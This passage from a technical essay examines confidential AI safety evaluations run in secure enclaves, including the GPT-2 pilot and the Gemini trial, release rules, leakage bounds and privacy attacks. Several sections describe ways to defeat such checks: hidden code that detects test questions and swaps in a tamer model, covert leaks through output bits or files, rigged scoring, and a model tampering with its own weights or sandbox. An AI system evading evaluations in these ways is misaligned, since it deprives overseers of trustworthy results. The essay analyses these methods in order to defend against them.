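How well the list works depends on the people who compile it. PyTorch has more than a thousand operations, and their names can be misleading. The function torch.from_file looks like it just creates an array of numbers, but with one setting switched on, PyTorch writes every later change in that array to a file. Hidden code could use it to leave the evaluator's questions on disk for another program to read. The function torch.load, which reads saved models, can run any code hidden in the file unless its safe mode is on. Somebody has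 to vet each function and its settings, and do it again for each new version of the library.

Trask and colleagues don't assign this job to anyone. The developer may know the functions best. Google, for instance, created JAX, one of the two libraries the paper uses as examples. An inspector that distrusts the developer would need its own experts or an independent reviewer.

The checking tool also has to reject hidden code that chooses a function while it is running. Python allows this, for example by assembling the function's name from separate letters, so a tool that only looks for forbidden names will miss some calls. The tool must also confirm that each name refers to the genuine library, because a developer that supplied an altered copy of PyTorch could make "add" do anything. The enclave's measurement must therefore include the library.

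According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 didn't check submitted code for dangerous operations. Once somebody had approved the code, the server ran it without proper isolation, so an attacker could take over the whole server. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10. The Gemini trial used version 0.10, which the entry doesn't list as affected. The older versions relied on the person approving the code to catch anything dangerous, which a reviewer can't do if the dangerous lines are blacked out.

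Even with a perfect list, hidden code can leak information through the output it is allowed to write. A score on 500 questions has only 501 possible values, which fit in nine bits. If the scoring code may return a 32-bit number, the other 23 bits are enough to reveal how many layers the model has, provided the program also gives the code access to the model. A strict format for the result limits such leaks.

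For a compliance check, it matters more that the list doesn't restrict what the hidden code calculates. A developer could use the same multiplications and additions as the model to build a classifier that recognises test questions. It could hide this classifier in the inference code, with a line that substitutes a tamer model's answer whenever the classifier detects a test. Every call would be on the list, and any list that blocked the classifier would also block the model. Trask and colleagues write that their method can give both sides confidence in privacy and in veracity, meaning that the machine runs the program it is supposed to run. For the blacked-out parts, their argument supports only privacy. To catch this trick, the inspector would have to confirm that the complete code, including the hidden lines, has the same hash as the code that serves customers.

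An evaluator can cheat too, because scoring code needs only arithmetic to mark every third answer wrong. The developer can make this harder by first running the hidden code on made-up answers whose correct marks are obvious.

Schnabl and colleagues instead run the auditor's unread test code in a sandbox, which also works for code that no tool can analyse. But a single flaw in the sandbox can expose everything, whereas an allow-list catches a forbidden call before the program starts. Cautious parties could use both methods.

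### The rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried joint approval on a GPU enclave in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions.

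Each organisation kept its files on its own PySyft server, and the enclave ran on a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations reviewed and signed the program. Their servers then sent the files to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the researcher received the result.

With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The team concluded that reaching agreement was the main thing to improve. Participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. Nobody on the call was risking a real secret, and a company's lawyers and security staff would presumably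 want more time before they approved a program that would run on its best model.

In the pilot, the researcher could see the model's full architecture. The team hoped to fix this with deferred execution, in which the evaluator's program only describes the operations to run, and the machine that holds the model runs them later. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still list this as a next step.

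### Testing Gemini on unseen prompts

Both sides used real secrets in the 2026 trial. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their writers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and even the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards didn't have general access to them.

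The enclave ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 GPU. The weights entered the enclave as it started. Google's own server software ran the model and exchanged data with the other programs through a channel inside the machine. AVERI held the key to its prompts and Gemini's answers, and its staff decrypted the answers and judged them.

AILuminate normally uses a set of evaluator models, described in MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, to decide which answers break the guidelines. In the trial, AVERI's staff did this work outside the enclave. The trial therefore seems to have had little need for secret scoring code, so it tested mainly the developer's half of the scheme. AVERI also received Gemini's full answers, not just a score. This reveals little about a model that anyone can pay to use, but a rival could use thousands of answers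 from an unreleased model to train a copy.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation of the same model, using its own private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

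AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own pilot report. Outsiders can study the method but can't tell how safe Gemini turned out to be, because the participants published no score. The missing score may have to do with MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which forbid anyone to publish results that aren't official MLCommons results. The technical paper also doesn't give the number of prompts in either evaluation. The full AILuminate suite has more than 24,000 prompts per language, but "small-scale" suggests that AVERI used far fewer.

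The paper gives no price for the trial either. It puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, but takes that figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post and reports no measurement from the trial. The account of the 2024 pilot also takes the figure from another source. Wang and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown on the same type of chip, though with other models. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the real bottleneck, but they don't say how many hours these took.

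| | 2024 pilot | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret weights |
| Test | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 |
| Attestation services | Microsoft's and Nvidia's | Google's |
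| Developer's code | Open to the researcher | Partly closed to inspection |
| Published findings | Time taken | Method, but no scores |

### How much still depended on Google

The 2026 trial protected more valuable secrets than the 2024 pilot, but gave Google more control over the process. Google owned both the model and the cloud, whereas the pilot used a cloud owned by Microsoft, which was neither the developer nor the evaluator.

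The trial also fell short of its own design. Gemini relies on proprietary functions that open-source libraries don't contain, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. Trask and colleagues concede that, as a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. Because some of the functions that the model's code called were hidden, the guarantee that hidden code can't send data out didn't cover the whole program.

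This will probably happen with other leading models, since developers write their own low-level functions to make models run faster on their chips. Rewriting the model with public functions would make it slower and might change its answers. An independent reviewer could instead read the proprietary functions under a confidentiality agreement and add them to the allow-list, but the inspector would then have to trust the reviewer.

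The paper names two more weaknesses. First, nobody outside Google can rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that the result is identical, because each build includes a private signing key. The operating system, which is part of a Google service called Confidential Space, does have open source code. Google also publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

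AVERI's prompts were therefore in readable form inside an enclave where AVERI couldn't inspect some of the code. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and AVERI had to rely on Google's services to confirm what was running in it. The evidence supports the claim that Google couldn't see the prompts by accident. To read them, somebody at Google would probably have had to plant a leak in the code AVERI couldn't inspect or misuse the attestation service. Isaac and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

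Isaac and colleagues present the trial as a way to prevent contamination, which they compare to a student accidentally seeing the exam questions in advance. The trial prevents contamination much better than testing through an API does. But a compliance inspection also has to work if the developer is trying to cheat, and the trial didn't include a developer who tried to.

An inspector would also have needed evidence that the model in the enclave was the one customers use. The paper reports no comparison of the two. A simple way to compare them would be to send the same harmless questions to the enclave and to Google's public service, with random variation switched off, and see whether the answers agree. This might expose a crude substitution, but it wouldn't catch a developer that swaps models only when it recognises a test question.

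A leak of Flash-Lite's weights would also have hurt Google far less than a leak of an unreleased flagship model's weights. Google had made Flash-Lite generally available in July 2025, and MINT Research cites Google's description of it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family.

It also ran on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The two terabytes of weights in the running example would fill 25 such GPUs, leaving no memory for running the model. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as their next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal proprietary information.

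Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of very capable models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights, its sandbox or the test software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But an ordinary measurement records only what the chip loaded at the start, so the enclave would also need software that keeps checking the system as it runs and that the model can't alter.

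### Who pays, and who sets the standard

Nearly everything known about the trial comes from its participants. Half of the paper's 30 authors have a Google affiliation, and its first author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, whose software the trial used. OpenMined also lists Google among its early funders. When someone asked on X whether DeepMind had paid for the audit, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits to use several of these companies' models, including Google DeepMind's. For audits on a larger scale, Brundage suggested a fund that the whole industry pays into, or a rule that companies pay for an audit but don't choose the auditor.

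Payment will matter more as audits become compulsory. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's report on the trial, argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to require that auditors get deep access and that the access be secure.

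The US government had begun studying the same technology before the trial. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the standards agency NIST that works on testing AI. They will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial or national security reasons. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. The uses it mentions, such as measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, are very different from inspecting a developer that may be cheating, but a standard could still specify who vets the allow-list and which functions belong on it.

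## Deciding which results may leave the enclave

In the general scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate metrics. In the Gemini trial, however, AVERI's staff received the model's full answers and judged them by hand. The same enclave can support either arrangement, depending on the release rule, the part of the signed plan that fixes which results may leave, in what form and to whom. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes a design with a strict release rule, under which the evaluation environment reveals only a disclosure in a format the two sides have agreed beforehand.

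### From one bit to a full log

The table lists possible outputs for the test of 500 secret questions. The sizes assume answers of 300 tokens, a one-page explanation of 700 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Output | Size | What the inspector gains | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the model is under the limit | Revealing which side of the limit it is on |
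| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 bits | How close the model is to the limit, and its trend over time | Showing rivals how fast it is progressing |
| Table of scores for 20 topics, in whole percentages | 133 bits | The model's strong and weak subjects | Hints about what the training emphasised |
| Right or wrong for each question | 500 bits | Faulty questions and odd patterns of errors | A fingerprint to compare with other models |
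| The model's answers | Up to 2.5 million bits | A chance to judge the answers itself | Text that a rival could use to train a copy |
| One-page explanation by a language-model auditor | Up to 12,000 bits | Reasons for the verdict, and leads to follow | Quotations from private code or data |
| Logs of the run | No fixed limit | Evidence that the run went normally | File names, sizes, timings and fragments of code |

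The explanation is much shorter than the 500 answers but can do more damage, because its author has read the developer's private files. Logs often reveal secrets too, even when they look harmless. An ordinary log records the size of the weights and of the serving code, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that either size can be highly sensitive.

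A pass/fail verdict can hide what the inspector is looking for. Suppose the rule caps the score at 60% and the model gets 5% on four-option questions. It passes, even though a score so far below the 25% expected from guessing is a sign of concealment. To catch this, the program can check for such patterns inside the enclave and return a third permitted result, "suspicious". Three possible results carry at most 1.6 bits, so the developer reveals very little.

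That works only for problems somebody anticipated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, warns that overly restrictive terms could stop them from pursuing unexpected findings, and recommends a way to request more access during a review. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that limited access and information can make evaluations less rigorous. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

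A release rule can allow for this by working in stages. The routine check returns one of three results. If the result is "suspicious", the plan lets the inspector see the scores by topic and, if those look odd, a sample of ten answers. An honest developer reveals little in most weeks, and both sides know beforehand what the developer must disclose after a bad result. For tests that need a model's internal signals, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that exposes these signals without the raw weights, followed by a controlled exit that limits how much anyone can extract. The interface is still a design that nobody has validated in practice.

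### How much an output can leak

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, puts a number on what an output reveals. Let P(h) be the probability that the inspector gives to each possible value h of a secret before the run. Its best single guess succeeds with probability

V = max P(h)

After the run, the inspector sees an output y and guesses the value of h that is now the most likely. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of success is

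V′ = Σ_y max_h P(h) · P(y | h)

If the program has N possible outputs, the sum has N terms. None of them can be larger than V, because P(y | h) is at most 1. Therefore

V′ ≤ N · V

and the leak, measured as log2(V′/V), is at most log2 N bits.

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proved that the leak is exactly log2 N bits if the program uses no randomness, all values of the secret are equally likely and all N outputs can occur. In one of his examples, a program copies the last five bits of a 32-bit number. It has 32 possible outputs, and seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the number from one in 4.3 billion to one in 134 million. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, explain that log2 N remains an upper limit whatever the observer knew beforehand, even if the observer only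 wants to guess part of the secret, some property of it, or a value close to it.

The bound protects the weights in the running example well. A trillion weights of 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A check that releases one bit a week lets out at most 52 bits a year, so copying the weights this way would take about 300 billion years. But a release rule that permits 10,000 scores, each written as a 64-bit number, could let out 640,000 bits, or 80 kilobytes. That is a 25-millionth of the size of the weights, but it is enough for a training script and a full description of the architecture. A score out of 500 needs only nine bits, so writing the scores that way would cut the total to about 11 kilobytes.

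The bound has to count every output the program can produce, including rare ones. Smith illustrates the danger with a program that prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. About seven-eighths of the information stays hidden as measured by Shannon entropy, the usual measure of average uncertainty, but the observer learns the whole secret one time in eight. A check that normally returns one bit but prints the contents of its memory when it crashes has the same flaw.

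The last program to handle the result should therefore be a short output filter that compares it with a list of permitted values and blocks anything else. In Rowstron's system, a hard-coded filter lets through only "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". If an inspector tricks the language model into quoting source code, the filter blocks the quotation. A second language model could instead read the output and remove sensitive passages, as in Duddu and He's design. This model can handle free text, which a list can't, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many bits leave the enclave.

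A filter limits what each answer can contain, and a query budget limits the number of answers. Rowstron has the developer issue a signed ticket for each session that states how many questions the inspector may ask, for example 40, and how many requests for files or searches the auditor may make per question, for example 50. The auditor in the enclave enforces both limits. If each answer is one of four options, it carries two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that this is too little to reconstruct the weights or a 256-bit encryption key, which is true for a single session. The budget has to cover all sessions together, because four sessions can leak 320 bits, more than the whole key. The developer can keep that count because it issues the tickets, while an enclave that erases its memory can't.

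How much the answers reveal also depends on what the questions ask. Smith compares guessing a password with a binary search. A wrong password guess rules out only one value, so 40 guesses can sort the possible secrets into at most 41 groups. Asking "is the number larger than this?" can halve the possibilities each time, so 40 such questions can separate about 1.1 trillion values. In both cases, each answer leaks at most one bit. An inspector who may move the limit between runs can find the exact score out of 500 with nine verdicts, even though the release rule permits only "pass" and "fail". The plan should therefore fix the limit as well as the form of the answer.

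### What a single bit can give away

Counting bits protects large secrets but does little for a secret with only two possible values. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer uses a certain training technique. One truthful bit raises this to 100%. The bound is correct, since the probability has only doubled, but the rival now knows the secret.

Alvim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a list of 1,000 users' random ten-bit passwords. A program that prints the name and password of one random user leaks ten bits about the list. The chance of guessing the complete list rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still practically zero, while the chance of guessing one user's password rises from one in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so Alvim and colleagues recommend also looking at the difference between the probabilities before and after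 the output. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define leakage as the largest factor by which an output can increase anyone's chance of correctly guessing any function of the secret. A developer could use this measure to limit the leak without predicting which fact a rival wants, but a factor of two would still be enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

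A few well-chosen questions can also reveal a design in detail. Rowstron tested his system on its own source code, with a draft of his paper as the reference. The inspector's model asked eight questions to judge whether the code implemented the paper, and the answers contained at most 16 bits in total. The model used these answers to write a paragraph on which parts of the design were present, including the limit on questions. An inspector with a good guess about a rival's method could use the same procedure to confirm it one part at a time.

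The two sides therefore need to restrict the subject of the questions as well as the number of bits. Rowstron mentions a simple extension in which the developer approves each question before the auditor answers it. This would stop an inspector from fishing for trade secrets but also show the developer what the inspector suspects. The signed plan in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* suggests a compromise in which both sides agree on a scope, such as "training on material about dangerous viruses", and the enclave rejects any question outside it. The inspector could then keep the exact question secret, but the developer would have to rely on a language model to recognise a question about training techniques disguised as one about viruses.

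### Noise for statistics about training data

For statistics about training data, the developer may need to protect individual records, such as a user's private conversation or a patient's file. An exact count can expose one of them. If an inspector learns that 20,000 documents matched a search yesterday and 20,001 match today, and knows which document the developer added in between, it knows that this document matches. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answer. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

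P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought it 50% likely that a certain record was in the data can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%.

The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The width of the noise, called its scale, is

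b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ = 1. Noise of size x has a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so shifting the true answer by Δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

For the dataset of a million documents with 20,000 biology protocols, ε = 1 means noise with a scale of 1, and the published count is within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. An error that small hardly matters for a total of 20,000. But the protection weakens with each answer, because the epsilons of repeated queries add up. If the inspector asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the answers together have ε = 100, which guarantees practically no protection. The average of those answers has a typical error of about 0.14, ten times smaller than that of a single answer, and rounding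 it almost always gives the exact count.

To keep the total ε at 1 over 100 queries, the program can give each query an ε of 0.01. The scale of the noise then rises to 100, and 95% of the answers are within 300 of the true count. For the 20,000 protocols, an error of 300 is 1.5%, which is still acceptable. If only 50 documents match, this much noise makes the answer useless.

This protection does not by itself limit how many bits leave the enclave. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) derives a limit on total leakage from ε, but that limit also depends on the number of individuals in the data and on how many values each can take. Suppose a program publishes a yes or no for each of ten billion documents and flips each answer with a probability of 27%. It satisfies ε = 1, since no single document's answer is reliable, but it releases ten billion bits, from which anyone can work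 out the makeup of the whole dataset quite precisely. A release rule for statistics therefore needs both a value of ε and a cap on the number of figures released.

Even with both, noise doesn't protect the developer's recipe. If 30% of the training text came from another model, a noisy count will still show about 30%, because differential privacy hides individual records but preserves totals. A developer that regards the proportion as a trade secret has to refuse the question or agree to reveal only whether the proportion exceeds a limit. Noise also works badly when searching for one banned document, because it is meant to make any single document hard to detect.

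### A release rule in use

British and American health agencies have put such a rule into practice. The UK Government Digital Service's post *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes a pilot that lets researchers study very rare childhood cancers with records from both countries. Some of these cancers affect fewer than two children per million each year, so a small number in a table could identify a particular child.

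Patient records stay in each agency's own systems, where approved queries produce only totals, such as the number of patients in each category. An enclave decrypts the two sets of totals and adds them, so neither agency sees the other's figures. The system then adds Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each combined total and hides any result below 5. The team chose these values after consulting NIST and running manual tests with dummy data.

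GDS reports that publishing the exact values helped the boards responsible for patient data discuss the risks in concrete terms. The English registry completed its approval process in about two months, while international projects usually take more than a year. The inspector and the developer could copy this part of the pilot by trying several release rules on invented data, checking the outputs, and writing the chosen numbers into the plan.

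If each patient falls into only one cell of a table, one patient can affect only one noisy number, and the whole table has ε = 1. But ten tables about the same patients can have a combined ε of 10, so the rule also needs a total ε for the project, which GDS's account doesn't give. The program should compare the noisy count, not the true count, with 5. Otherwise a cell with five patients would always disappear when one of them left, and such an abrupt change breaks the privacy guarantee.

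The pilot's partners wanted accurate medical statistics, and neither suspected the other of hiding anything. In an inspection, however, the small-cell rule, which hides every number below 5, could conceal a violation that involved only three banned protocols.

### Why a verdict should not be noisy

Noise that is harmless in a count can decide a verdict. Suppose the rule allows at most 10,000 protocols and the noise has a scale of 100. A developer with 20,000 protocols has practically no chance of passing. One with 10,050 passes if the noise is below −50, and the probability of that is

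½ · e^(−50/100) ≈ 30%

An honest developer with 9,950 protocols fails as often as the guilty one passes. If the guilty developer can repeat the check with fresh noise, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

The inspector can allow a margin for the noise by failing every noisy count above 9,609, which gives a developer with more than 10,000 protocols at most a 1% chance of passing. But an honest developer then has to stay below about 9,218 to be 99% sure of passing, so the noise in effect tightens the rule by about 8%.

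For a single verdict, it is usually better to compute the exact count inside the enclave and release only "pass" or "fail". That reveals at most one bit, and the same data always gives the same verdict. The exact verdict isn't differentially private, because one record could change it when the count is right at the limit. If that risk is unacceptable, the developer can keep its count well away from the limit. Noise is better suited to published statistics, since a reader of a table can tolerate an error of 300, while a developer that fails by chance may have to stop selling its model.

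### Who reads the result first

When the two sides submit their code in Trask and colleagues' scheme, they also decide whether one or both of them will receive the result, so the developer exercises its control before the code runs. In OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the model owner likewise approves the auditor's code, by hand or automatically, before the auditor can download the answer to a specific question.

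A cautious developer may also want to read each message before it leaves the enclave. This would catch a leak that nobody noticed in the code, but it would also let the developer withhold unfavorable results. If a message contained the model's answers, it would also reveal much about the secret questions. In the Gemini trial, according to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so it could not have checked what AVERI took away. That risk was small because anyone could use the model, but an unreleased model might repeat its hidden instructions or passages of private training text in its answers.

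In Rowstron's protocol, the auditor sends each verdict to the developer and issues the inspector's certificate only after the developer signs the verdict. By signing, the developer confirms that it showed the evidence and accepts that the auditor reached this conclusion. The signature makes it hard for the developer to dispute the result later, but a developer that dislikes a verdict can refuse to sign, so the plan would have to treat a missing signature as a fail.

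An automatic filter can inspect results in the developer's place, so that the developer can't veto them. The filter checks that the result is on the list of permitted values, and the enclave then posts it in the public log, padded and encrypted for the inspector. The developer gets its own copy only once the log has confirmed receipt. It can't read the outgoing message, but it has approved the filter's source code, attestation confirms that this filter ran, and its own network records show whether exactly one message of the agreed length left the machine. The padding and encryption must leave no way to hide extra bits in the message, which is hard to ensure.

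The developer's copy of the results should contain less than the inspector's, because results also leak information about the test. Trask and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading company had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the one that scored best. A developer that received an exact score after each run could do the same with a secret test, keeping whichever version happened to suit it best without ever seeing a question. Limiting the number of runs and returning only a simple verdict gives the developer much less information for making that choice.

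### Appeals after a wrong "fail"

Even a good check will sometimes fail an honest developer. If a weekly check does this 1% of the time, an honest developer has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong "fail" in a year. Judgements by language models are especially risky in borderline cases. Rowstron concludes from his own tests that people should read the verdict in detail and not rely on the final word, but a strict release rule lets only that word out. Allowing "unsure" as an answer helps, because the auditor then doesn't have to accuse the developer when the case is doubtful.

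The auditor in a box comes with a proposed appeals procedure, which assumes that if an accusation is wrong, evidence exists that would disprove it. After a "fail", the developer has a fixed time to submit that evidence or propose a further question whose answer would clear it. For example, if the auditor has misclassified a filter for dangerous biology texts as a program that collects them, the developer can submit the code that deletes whatever the filter finds. The language model in the enclave assesses the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed. The appeal doesn't allow the developer to slip data out or the inspector to widen the investigation.

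An appeals procedure lets the two sides make the first check stricter, so that it misses fewer real violations at the expense of flagging more innocent cases. The burden of proof then falls on the developer, which has the evidence and a strong motive to produce it.

Some wrong results leave no such evidence. If a model exceeded a score limit through bad luck with the questions, the only sensible appeal is a new test with fresh questions. Suppose a compliant model fails 5% of the time and a noncompliant model passes 5% of the time. If the two tests are independent, a second chance lowers the compliant model's risk of failing to 0.25% but raises the noncompliant model's chance of passing to almost 10%. Each further appeal makes both more likely to pass, so the plan should limit the number of appeals.

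A dishonest developer could also keep appealing with slightly different explanations until the language model accepts one. To discourage this, the proposal has the enclave record each rejected query, each appeal and its outcome in a public ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. For a successful appeal, the enclave adds a few words on what changed, such as the correction of a misspelled name. A cheating developer's record would show a long series of failures instead of the occasional, immediately successful appeal expected from an honest developer.

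The ledger itself shows competitors and customers that a check went against the developer, when this happened and how often. The short summaries also leave the enclave, and the language model that writes them has read private material. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits, more than a year of weekly verdicts. Choosing each summary from a list of 16 standard reasons, such as "missing context" or "duplicate record", would reduce this to four bits. The two sides could also keep the ledger between themselves and a court, but then outsiders could not see repeated attempts to defeat the check.

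A successful appeal corrects the verdict but doesn't undo what the first verdict revealed. If the false "fail" was a signal from a rigged auditor, the auditor's owner has already learned about the training technique it was looking for, and the successful appeal confirms that nothing else was wrong. A developer that wins several appeals in a row should therefore be able to demand a different auditor, even though its official record is clean.

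## How a check can leak weights, data and methods

A release rule fixes the form of each result, but an inspector who obeys it can still learn secrets by combining many results, choosing questions for what else the answers reveal, or reading signals that nobody counted as results. Suppose the inspector in the running example follows the signed plan exactly while working for a rival company. The rival wants to know which data went into the trillion-parameter model and how the developer built it, and would also like the weights.

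### Many counts, one record

Suppose the plan lets the inspector count the training documents that meet any condition it chooses, but hides every count below 5. The inspector asks how many user conversations mention anthrax, and the answer is 4,812. It then asks the same question but excludes pharmacists in one small town, and the answer is 4,811. If the inspector knows that the town has only one pharmacist, it can tell that one of that person's conversations mentions anthrax. Hiding small counts doesn't prevent this technique, called differencing, because both counts are large.

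The developer could refuse any question that covers nearly the same documents as an earlier one, but this is easy to get around. Let P and Q be two groups of 500 documents with no overlap, and let x be a document in neither group. Then

count(P, Q and x together) − count(P) − count(Q)

is 1 if x matches and 0 if it doesn't. Any two of these three questions differ by at least 500 documents.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct most of a secret dataset from approximate counts. They treated the dataset as a list of n secret bits, one per record, and let the attacker ask for the number of ones in any group of records. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group and each answer is within E of the truth. The attacker then writes down any list of bits whose counts are all within E of the answers. Let k be the number of records where the true bit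 is 1 but the attacker wrote 0. For this group, the true count is k and the attacker's count is 0. Both are within E of the same answer, so k is at most 2E. The same argument covers the records where the attacker wrote 1 by mistake, so the list has at most 4E errors in total. With 1,000 records and answers within 10 of the truth, the attacker gets at least 96% of the records right.

Dinur and Nissim also showed that asking about random groups of records works nearly as well as asking about every possible group. The number of questions then grows only a little faster than the number of records, n, whereas asking about every possible group in a dataset of 1,000 records would take 2^1000 questions. With random groups, the attacker can rebuild almost the whole dataset unless the errors in the answers are at least around √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 records.

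The developer can add noise to the answers under a limit on the total privacy loss (ε), or the two sides can agree on a short list of questions before anyone sees an answer. The developer can check a short list for combinations of questions that isolate a record. But fixing the list in advance prevents the inspector from asking follow-up questions, which are often the most useful part of an investigation.

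### Was this text in the training data?

The memorization that helps an inspector check a training transcript also lets outsiders guess whether a particular text was in the training data, which is called membership inference. A rival could try to use the perplexity check to learn which licensed archives or customer files the developer used. An inspector who may choose the test text can submit pages from one archive and see whether the model predicts them unusually well.

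Researchers usually score these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Many early successes came from flaws in the test design. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as outside texts. Because the articles' content and style had changed, a simple word-counting program could identify 94.7% of the training texts, with a false alarm rate of 5%, without using the model at all. For a fairer test, the team took a model saved partway through training and compared texts already used to train it with texts that would be used later. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods did significantly better than guessing.

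Stronger methods compare the target with other models, some trained on the text in question and some not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, the largest with a billion parameters. Their attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target was trained on each text only once, as is common in large training runs. Repeating texts during training made them easier to identify. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

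The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. The model's developers had already published a run that used the same data in the same order without the added documents, which gave the team an almost perfect comparison model.

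In the main group of documents, a single exposure made each token only about 2% more likely on average, so the standard comparison found just 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false alarm rate. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate documents had been in the training data, it would flag 38 of them correctly and 990 others wrongly. Refinements such as a separate threshold for each type of text raised the detection rate to as much as 31.4%. When no comparison model was used and results were pooled across text types, every method scored within 0.07 of guessing.

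Collections are much easier to recognise than single documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair. They needed 87 pairs when the comparison model was an earlier public checkpoint. The method also found most single papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times. About 89% of the average effect survived the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about a licensed archive of thousands of texts than about any one text in it.

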